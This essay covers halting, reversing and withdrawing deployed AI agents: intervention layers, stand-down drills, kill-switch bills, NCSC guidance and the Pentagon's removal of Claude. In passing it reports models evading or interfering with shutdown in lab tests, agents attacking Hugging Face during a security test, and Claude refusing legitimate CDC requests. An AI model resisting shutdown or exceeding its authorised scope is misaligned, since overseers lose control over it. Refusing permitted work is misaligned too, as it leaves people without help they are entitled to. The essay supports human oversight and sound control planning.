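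Armed forces have the strongest case for secrecy, because a published account of a targeting failure can show an enemy how the system works. That justifies limiting who reads the account, but not leaving it unwritten or keeping it inside the command that made the mistake. IAPS proposes secure channels through which developers could tell the government about their internal models, and a military command could report to cleared legislators in a similar way. A congressional committee could read the Minab findings in private and check whether analysts' corrections now reach the target database.

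## Stopping a running system

A committee that reads about a targeting failure months later can only change the next system, but someone who spots a fault while a system is running has to stop it first. EU law already requires a kill function for trading algorithms and will require a stop button or something similar for high-risk AI. These controls work only if they reach the part of the system that is acting. In the logistics case, the operator had a suspend command, but the shipments kept moving.

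### Where to halt an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which Homeland Security Newswire describes as the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model produces the next step and the harness carries it out. Blocking the harness stops the agent's actions even if the model is still generating text. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but the harness may finish the steps it has already received, and other systems may keep processing queued tasks.

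The table lists seven layers at which people can intervene. The times are rough estimates for a well-prepared organisation.

| Layer | Who can act | How fast | What may keep running | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | Operator | Seconds | The agent's other tasks, and helpers it has already started | Nothing |
| Agent's process | Operator or IT staff | Seconds to minutes | Jobs passed to other systems | All the agent's tasks |
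| Credentials | Whoever manages the accounts | Seconds to an hour | The agent itself, and any other login it holds | Everything that shares the login |
| Network access | Security staff | Minutes | Work on the isolated machine, and queues outside it | Other software on the same connection |
| Deployer's service | A senior manager, through IT staff | Minutes to hours | Orders already sent to outside firms | The tool, for all staff |
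| Developer's service | The developer | Minutes, once it has decided | Copies on other people's computers | The model, for every customer |
| Hardware | Data-centre staff | Minutes | Copies on other machines | Everything else on those machines |

Cancelling a task or killing the process is quick but easy to get wrong. Engineers often set important software to restart automatically after a crash, so an operator who kills an agent may find it running again a minute later.

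Revoking credentials is usually a better first move. Without them the agent can't pay, prescribe or send anything, but its memory and logs survive for investigators. Revocation can take time to work, because many systems give software a temporary pass and don't check again until it expires. An agent with a 60-minute pass may keep working for up to an hour after someone disables its account, while a five-minute pass limits the delay to five minutes. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials and a gateway for agents' tool calls, where staff can watch for sudden spikes in activity or repeated refusals of permission.

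Cutting the network isolates an agent that may hold logins nobody knows about. It can also stop staff from sending commands to the machine, so they should revoke the credentials first. In September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, which aims to monitor agents at the hardware layer and quarantine any that leave their boundaries. Switching off the power may destroy unsaved logs, so it is a poor choice if a gentler method will work.

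Staff should generally stop the narrowest layer that they are sure contains the fault, check that the actions have ceased, and widen the stop if they haven't. If they don't know which of 30 agents is faulty, it is better to halt all 30 and restart them one at a time.

### Hosted models and local copies

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The deployer's agent sends a request over the network for each step, so the deployer can prevent new decisions by stopping the requests, and the host can do so by not answering them.

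A copy on the deployer's own servers needs no outside connection, so the developer can't halt it without access to those servers. An army is unlikely to grant that access on a classified network. A US court has examined this question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Suppose a developer discovers that its model invents map coordinates under certain conditions. It can block the hosted version the same day. To stop the classified copies, it has to reach someone with the right clearance, who must then find and shut down each one, including those on backup servers that start automatically when the main ones fail.

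An advantage of a local copy is that no supplier can switch it off in the middle of an operation. But if the headquarters fails to shut it down, nobody else can. An army that runs its own copies therefore needs an accurate list of where they are and an officer on every shift who can shut them down.

### 320 payments

Suppose a company's agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, at 20 payments a minute. Staff take 10 minutes to notice, 5 to decide to stop it and 1 to revoke its credentials:

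20 × (10 + 5 + 1) = 320 payments

At £500 each, that is £160,000, and stopping the agent recalls none of it.

Of the 320 payments, 200 go out before anyone notices, 100 while people decide and 20 during the revocation. A faster kill switch could therefore prevent at most 20 payments. Letting the clerk on duty suspend the agent without asking a manager might cut the decision to one minute and prevent 80. An alarm that went off after two minutes would prevent 160. Together, the alarm and the clerk's authority to suspend the agent would reduce the total to 80.

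The clerk will sometimes stop an agent that is working correctly. Stopping it for an hour delays 1,200 payments, but most of them can go out later the same day. Because a false alarm does so little harm, the company should make the agent easy to stop.

A hold on outgoing payments also helps, provided someone cancels the payments still in the queue. If the payment system keeps each payment for 10 minutes before release, only 120 will have left when the clerk revokes the agent's credentials at minute 16, and another 200 will be waiting. Revoking the credentials does not cancel those 200, because the payment system has already accepted them. They will continue to leave at 20 a minute until someone cancels them.

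### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, published guidance on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after the summer's incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it was a blog post with interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. DIGIT reports that the advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments agents work in.

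The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs, work out in advance how it might fail, and keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach. They should log and audit agents' actions so they can trace each one to a particular system or user. They should also be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. The agency's reason is that the risks increase as autonomy grows, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

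According to the newsletter CyberMaterial, the NCSC told organisations in earlier guidance to establish who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who has the authority to shut it down before deploying it. In the payment example, up to 100 payments depended on who had the authority to shut the agent down.

Few organisations seem to have tested whether they can shut down a running AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells data-security products and so has an interest in a worrying result, but even a much lower figure would mean that many deployers are relying on a shutdown method they have never tested.

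### Stand-down drills

In laboratory tests, many models complied with an order to shut down, but some sometimes evaded or interfered with it. A deployer should therefore put the stop mechanism outside the model, so that it works whether or not the model complies. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a convincing instruction to stop does little good if the agent can keep using its tools.

The article proposes a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The agents get no access to live systems until they pass. They have to be tested together, because one agent may have passed some of its work to another, or may be assigned to restart any agent that stops responding.

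A larger group of agents is harder to stop completely, even if the agents don't cooperate. If each agent stops properly 99% of the time and failures are independent, a group of 200 stops completely in only 13% of attempts (0.99²⁰⁰). On average, two agents keep running. Shutting off something all the agents depend on, such as the payment gateway, avoids this problem but creates a single point of failure.

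A bank could run a useful drill in a realistic copy of its payment system. While 20 agents process invoices, a supervisor gives the stop order without warning the staff on duty, and an observer starts a clock. She ignores what the agents report about themselves and watches the systems they act on: the payment queue, the email server and the list of active logins. She keeps watching for longer than the longest timer any agent could have set, because a scheduled job may show no activity until it runs. The stopping time is the time from the order to the last action she sees.

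One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop works reliably. By the rule of three used earlier for samples, the bank would need about 60 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the stop fails less than one time in 20. It can automate most of these in the test copy and run a few on the live system at quiet times to check that the two behave alike. It also has to repeat the drills whenever it adds an agent or a tool.

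### Three American proposals

Legislators have concentrated on the developer's layer. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, described in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It asked officials to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced ("frontier") models, with an independent body regularly checking that it works.

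| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's order and the proposals that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must build the switch | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US | Developers of large AI systems |
| Who may use it | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | The company | The company first, then state officials if it cannot or will not act |
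| Grounds | For an order, a "covered incident" has occurred | A system has become uncontrollable, in Kennedy's description | For an order, compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Status | In a House committee in late August | Senate blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September | Bill drafted by late November, not yet law |

Lieu and Moran's bill is the most detailed. A company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end all access to it, or suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. After an order from the Secretary, it would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify this independently, the confirmation step missing from the logistics case. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

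That fine is a weaker deterrent than it seems. A company whose models bring in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day from them, so a full shutdown could cost it more than the maximum fine. The government could also go to court, which may be a stronger deterrent.

A covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and concealment from a monitoring system. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This category requires no minimum harm, so it would let the Secretary act before anyone was hurt, but it could also cover minor errors, such as a shopping agent buying the wrong groceries. The main safeguard against overreaction is the requirement that an order be proportionate.

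The bill does not count incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while taking a security test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's servers. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, but IT Brew reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure.

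The bill also conflicts with President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system US forces depend on. Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to keep the ability to disable their systems, with no exception for military customers. If it passed as written, officials would have to decide whether it applies to copies on classified networks.

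The bill has not advanced far. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as H.R. 9917 and showed it in committee in late August. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027. Kennedy tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

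California has moved faster, and has also changed course. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced new recommendations on 18 November, under which developers would prepare and verify shutdown procedures and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Akul Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's staff have since drafted a bill and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,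 Anthropic releases*, so his timetable gives them little more than two weeks. If they miss it, his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

None of these proposals is designed for the failures in the four settings. Lieu and Moran's bill would not require a hospital or police force that only uses a model to build anything. Deployers still need their own off switches, because a wrong drug list or a false admission would rarely justify shutting down a model for the whole country.

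### Objections to kill switches

A developer can't switch off a model that people have downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and physical networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before switching it off. California's report acknowledges that models already on independent servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

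In an interview reproduced by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu answers that the models already hacking other companies are advanced closed ones, which developers keep on their own or rented computers. That is a good reason to have a switch for closed models, but the switch would not protect against open ones. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security gives more practical advice for open models in IT Brew, which is to control the agents you run and use ordinary defences to keep out other people's.

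The second difficulty is that other services depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight, especially if officials triggered it too readily or without clear standards. Paul asked the Senate whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Lieu and Moran's revenue threshold would exempt most makers of such software, but if their software ran on a large company's model, it would stop when the model did.

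Both federal and Californian drafters have tried to limit this damage. The House bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of ordering milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability. California's report calls for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and for officials to lift the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These provisions reduce needless shutdowns but don't keep a hospital running during a justified one, which is why Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should list the processes that rely on AI and prepare fallbacks for the important ones. A second supplier can be a fallback only if its product runs on a different model.

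A government could also abuse the power by calling an ordinary fault a loss of control and shutting down the main product of an AI company it is in a dispute with. Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the decision to the company, which then has to choose between its revenue and other people's safety, perhaps on incomplete evidence. Anthropic has suggested that California should instead ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A court is a sound check on a planned release, but an attack in progress may be over before the hearing starts.

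California's report and the House bill both let officials act first and the company appeal afterwards. In California, the order would stand during judicial review unless a court suspended it. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. A request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A wrongful order might therefore last a week or more, which is a serious drawback but a reasonable one to accept for the sake of speed if the grounds for an order are narrow. California's grounds are narrower than those in the House bill, under which a loss of control need not involve any danger.

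### When a sudden stop is dangerous

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose a hospital's agent is switching a patient from an injected blood thinner to a tablet. It cancels the injection, but someone halts it before it orders the tablet. The patient now gets neither drug, and the night nurse sees nothing due on the chart.

Stopping a financial agent partway through a transaction can also cause problems. If a clerk stops a payment agent between sending a payment and recording it, the invoice still looks unpaid, and whoever takes over may pay it again. If a trading agent is stopped after buying shares but before selling the contract meant to offset their risk, the bank is left exposed to that risk.

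Engineers can prevent some of this by making paired steps atomic, meaning that either both take effect or neither does. The hospital's record system would then keep the injection active until it accepted the tablet order, so a halt at any moment would leave the patient on exactly one of them.

In combat, losing information is a greater danger than leaving steps half-finished. A headquarters under air attack might use an agent to combine reports into a map of friendly and hostile aircraft and to suggest which battery should fire. If an officer halts the agent and the map freezes, crews may mistake old positions for current ones and shoot at their own side. Ordering all crews to hold fire is no safer if hostile aircraft are a minute away.

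For such cases, designers need a safe reduced mode, in which the system cannot take new consequential actions but still provides any function whose loss would harm people. The House bill lists several suitable measures for the Secretary to consider, including disabling a single capability and moving the work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. In the headquarters, the agent would stop suggesting targets. The map would stay on screen, fed directly from radar and aircraft transponders. It would show the time of the last update beside each aircraft and none of the agent's labels. Crews would confirm targets by radio.

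In the hospital, the agent would lose its ability to change orders but could still display the medication list. It would give the pharmacist a list of every change it had started but not finished, and she would check that list against the record system because the agent may be wrong about what it has done.

An earlier version is a riskier fallback, because it may contain the same fault or an older one. Knight Capital's engineers removed their new code from seven servers, which made the losses worse. A deployer that plans to return to an earlier version should run it on current data first.

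The reduced mode also needs staff. If the hospital discharges 60 patients a day and each takes 15 minutes without the agent, the work takes 15 staff hours. With only eight hours to spare, the hospital can discharge 32 patients, so it has to decide in advance who can wait. This estimate holds only if staff still know how to do the job, and the colonoscopy study gives some reason to check that they do.

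A full stop is sometimes right despite the harm it does. A reduced mode works only if the system's limits hold, so it is unsuitable for an agent that is already getting round them. If the pharmacist sees a new change to a drug order after the agent has supposedly lost the power to make one, the hospital should shut the agent down completely and send someone to every bedside with a paper chart.

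## Reversing the effects and withdrawing the system

Using paper charts protects patients from further mistakes by the agent, but it does not correct the earlier ones. Wrong entries remain in the hospital's records, family doctors have received copies of them, and some patients have already taken the wrong drug. The hospital also has to decide whether to bring the agent back and, if not, who will do the agent's work.

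### Why a backup is rarely enough

Suppose the agent altered 900 medication entries over three days, while staff made 4,000 correct entries. Restoring the backup from before the fault would undo all 4,900 changes, including new prescriptions that patients need tonight. Reversing only the agent's 900 changes would keep the staff's work, but the hospital can do that only if the agent had its own account. At three minutes an entry, a pharmacist would need 45 hours to check the 900 entries.

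Other people may have acted on the wrong entries. If a doctor halved a dose because the list wrongly showed a second drug that would interact with it, deleting the second drug from the list still leaves the patient on half the dose she needs. The pharmacist has to find out who read each wrong entry and what they did next. A log that records only changes won't show who read an entry.

### Trades, payments and loans

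American stock exchanges can cancel a trade as clearly erroneous if its price was far enough from the market price, and a firm generally has to request this within 30 minutes. After Knight Capital's failure in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to close its other unwanted positions at a loss. The rule is strict because the people on the other side of a trade did nothing wrong and may already have resold the shares. Finding the trades is easy because each is recorded with its time and the firm's name.

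After a mistaken payment, the sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient may have spent it or may claim it was owed.

A bank that has wrongly refused loans must search its files to find the people affected. Suppose its model gave lower scores to applicants from certain streets for four months. The bank reassesses 12,000 refusals and finds 300 people who should have had a loan. It can offer them one now and compensate those who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, but it can't give an applicant a house that someone else has since bought.

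### Records and devices

A hospital should correct a medical record by adding to it rather than erasing the mistake, because a later doctor may need to know why a colleague chose an odd treatment. If a hospital accepts a patient's correction, US privacy rules require it to make reasonable efforts to tell others who hold the wrong information and might rely on it.

The hospital can find the affected patients by listing every note that the faulty version of the software drafted, then searching those notes for the kind of error it made. If the error was a false penicillin allergy, the hospital would look for penicillin allergies that first appear in an AI-drafted note. Omissions are harder to find, because there is no wrong word to search for. Staff have to compare the notes with recordings or pharmacy data, if the hospital still has them.

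The manufacturer of a medical device can recall it, which may mean collecting the product or correcting it where it is. The manufacturer uses its customer list to tell hospitals which versions are faulty. Companies generally treat AI scribes as outside device law, so a hospital that uses one may depend on the supplier's goodwill or a contract clause to hear about a fault that another hospital found.

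### Convictions and deaths

Courts can reopen criminal cases, but somebody has to identify them first. Two scandals that did not involve generative AI show how slow the process can be. In Massachusetts, it emerged in 2012 that a chemist, Annie Dookhan, had falsified drug tests. The state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 cases in 2017, after prosecutors had listed the defendants. In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls at branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the software. Parliament quashed hundreds of these convictions with a single Act in 2024 because individual appeals were taking too long.

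In both scandals the authorities could work out which cases depended on the chemist or the software. A police force that kept no record of which reports were drafted with AI would have to guess which cases were affected. Even with a list, it would need to find the cases in which a doubtful statement in the report affected the outcome, including those that ended in a guilty plea before anyone tested the evidence. Quashing a conviction would clear the person's name but could not undo any years already spent in prison.

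Nobody can reverse a death, but a government can investigate it, tell the family the truth and pay compensation. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks and later offered the relatives condolence payments. It has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike.

After a strike like Minab, a search for affected cases can still save lives if it covers targets that nobody has hit yet. Staff would look for other entries in the target database older than the latest satellite images, and for analysts' remarks that were never added to it.

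### The order of a response

These repairs compete for the same staff, and doing them in the wrong order can make matters worse. A deployer can follow five steps:

1. **Contain.** Stop the actions, including queued ones, and confirm that they have stopped.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the logs, the prompts, the documents the model retrieved and the exact version of the model before anyone changes them.
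3. **Trace the effects.** List the people and records affected, and whoever received copies.
4. **Repair.** Begin with the harm that will become irreversible soonest.
5. **Decide on return.** Restart the system only after tests on the cases that failed and on fresh ones.

Preserving evidence is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. The same prompt can produce different text on a second attempt, and a developer may retire the version that made the mistake. Staff who edit the prompt before saving it may never learn what went wrong. But if a patient is due to receive a wrong injection in ten minutes, the nurse should hold the drug and photograph the screen rather than wait for a complete copy of the logs.

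The steps can also overlap. If tracing reveals a second agent with the same fault, the hospital has to go back to containment. People whose savings target depends on the agent should not decide the last step. Those who do decide need to know where the fault was, because replacing the model will not fix a faulty data transfer.

The RAND report by Somani and colleagues and Gruetzemacher's framework are both relevant to this sequence, though they focus on emergency response to catastrophes. The RAND report covers the detection, escalation and containment of potentially catastrophic incidents.

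Escalation suits an ordinary hospital well. The hospital needs to decide in advance who can declare an incident, how a night pharmacist reaches that person, and what happens if nobody answers. Gruetzemacher's distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery also helps on a small scale, because staff can use it to decide which repairs can wait. Emergency government powers, coordination between countries and plans for a system that resists its operators are meant for a catastrophe. A hospital with 900 wrong entries will spend most of its time tracing and correcting them, one patient at a time.

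### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Withdrawing a system permanently takes longer than halting it, because something else must take over its work. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude is unusually well documented, since both sides had to explain their actions in court.

The cause was a contract dispute, not a malfunction. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline for the company to agree.

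On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

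Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency can block a chatbot that staff reach through a website in an afternoon, but the Pentagon used Claude inside other systems.

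In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and only if the request included a plan to reduce the risk.

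Progress was slower than the order implied. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the move was about two-thirds complete by June. On 10 September he put it at about 90%, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. If Michael's estimates are right, getting from two-thirds to 90% took roughly as long as the first two-thirds, though he did not say what they measured.

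On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after the order and 39 days after the six months ran out. MeriTalk gives a later deadline of 29 September, which the Pentagon would have missed by less than a week. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, says the reason for the delay is unclear.

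Several people told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and military operations against Iran. They called it a critical tool for sorting through vast amounts of information. Multiple sources also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, where officials often used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources do not clearly date Claude's use within Maven, so both accounts could be accurate if the recent use was outside it. If the sources meant that Maven was still running Claude in late September, either they or Michael was wrong. Michael had an interest in making the move look smooth. The sources were mostly anonymous, and some were former officials or contractors who may not have known which models were then in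 use.

### What the removal shows

The case is good evidence that a large organisation can need many months to replace a model built into its other software. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments on automation bias, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play". The Pentagon also needed its supplier's help to stop using the model. It said in March that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), but it kept using the product for another seven months.

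The removal of Claude does not show how fast the Pentagon could stop a dangerous model. Nobody claimed that Claude was sending false coordinates or ignoring orders, and commanders were using it in a war, so they had good reason to switch gradually. An emergency stop might have taken minutes, but it would have interrupted whatever work depended on Claude that day.

No one had to reverse Claude's past work, either. If the model had been withdrawn after a malfunction, staff would have had to find and recheck the briefs and target lists it had influenced. No published account describes such a review. It is also unclear whether replacing the model made targeting any more accurate, since a new model can rank an outdated entry just as easily.

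### Two courts on the supplier's power

Anthropic sued in two courts, and each dealt with a different way a supplier might interfere with a military model.

In March, Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Judge Rita Lin in California rejected this argument on 27 August. She found that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The company can't see what the military asks the model, and it has no technical means to enforce its contractual restrictions on use. A supplier can, however, cut off access to a model that it hosts itself.

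Lin's finding relies on a sworn statement from an Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, not on an independent inspection. But the government offered nothing to rebut it and dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch the model off. It argued instead that the company could "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

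The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under a different law and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to act on that risk.

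The two rulings are compatible as statements about technology. A model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. This happened in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some staff requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon had a special version whose monitoring filter could record risky prompts but not block them. Neither court published findings on how often that version refused a legitimate order. The Pentagon could measure this by giving the model several thousand realistic requests before a mission.

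The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and contract work, MeriTalk reports, while Lin's ruling still stands against the government's wider restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary.

### Who should control the model

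The Pentagon believes people answerable to voters should decide how an army uses its tools. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said the two forbidden categories had large grey areas and that negotiating each use with a company was unworkable. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception. During a missile attack, such a call could easily take longer than the time left to respond. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm.

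Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company based its limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

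The government has the better argument about who should decide, but Anthropic has the better argument about what the decision requires, because a developer usually knows most about how its model fails. An army can use that knowledge without giving the developer a veto. It can demand the test results, run its own tests and record its reasons for going ahead against the developer's advice. A written restriction also helps the buyer, who can read it before signing and choose another supplier. That choice is realistic only if the buyer can leave without losing a capability it needs immediately.

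### Substitute models

Michael later said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because another developer might have produced a better one. The Pentagon now uses several. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. These are the impressions of an official with a stake in the matter, not test results. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

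A substitute has to be ready before the deployer needs it. A hospital that summarises 2,000 records a week with one model might send 100 of them through a second, so that staff keep its prompts and logins up to date and learn the errors it tends to make. One model may tend to leave out old allergies and the other to confuse two similar drug names, so a reviewer who knows only the first will look for the wrong errors on the day of the switch. This arrangement requires a second contract and a second set of tests.

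### People who can take over

When no model is safe to use, people have to do the work, and managers often plan for the first day of an outage but not the tenth. Suppose a bank receives 500 fraud alerts a day. With its model the team can handle 550, and without it only 200:

backlog = (alerts per day − manual capacity) × days without the model

After ten days, 3,000 alerts are waiting. Once the model returns, the team can handle only 50 extra alerts a day, so it needs another 60 days to catch up. Some customers will lose money while their alerts wait. The bank could train staff from other departments to help, or decide beforehand to handle only alerts above a certain sum.

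Having enough investigators is not sufficient if they have lost the skill to work without the model, so the bank could have each of them work several cases a month without it. The bank also has to keep the old tools, because an investigator who remembers how to trace a payment can't do it if the bank has cancelled her access to the database she used.

### Exit plans under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan for the loss of any outside technology supplier whose service supports a critical or important function. The firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming the service to its clients.

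The firm must put its exit plan in writing, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. Before signing, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

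A bank that uses a language model to screen payments could properly test the model's replacement by running a day's payments through both and comparing the two sets of results. A plan that only names a second supplier does not show how many frauds the replacement would miss.

DORA's strictest duties depend on what the firm classifies as critical, and a model's role can change without the firm noticing. A model that started by summarising complaints may end up deciding which ones the bank answers first. A bank can also depend on a model indirectly, as happened with Claude inside Maven. It may buy one company's screening software, which runs on another company's model, and so have no contract with the model's developer. DORA requires the bank's contract to say whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions, which gives the bank a chance to ask whose model the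 software uses.

A transition period also works only if the supplier is able and allowed to continue. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic "effective immediately", though the government later conceded that the order had no legal basis. A contractor that obeyed would have had no time to migrate. A bank therefore needs a plan for losing its model overnight as well as one for replacing it over six months.

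DORA does not cover hospitals, police forces or armies, but they can write the same terms into their own contracts. A hospital buying an AI scribe could require six months' continued service after notice, an export of every draft and log in a readable format, and a yearly trial in which one ward works for a day without the scribe.
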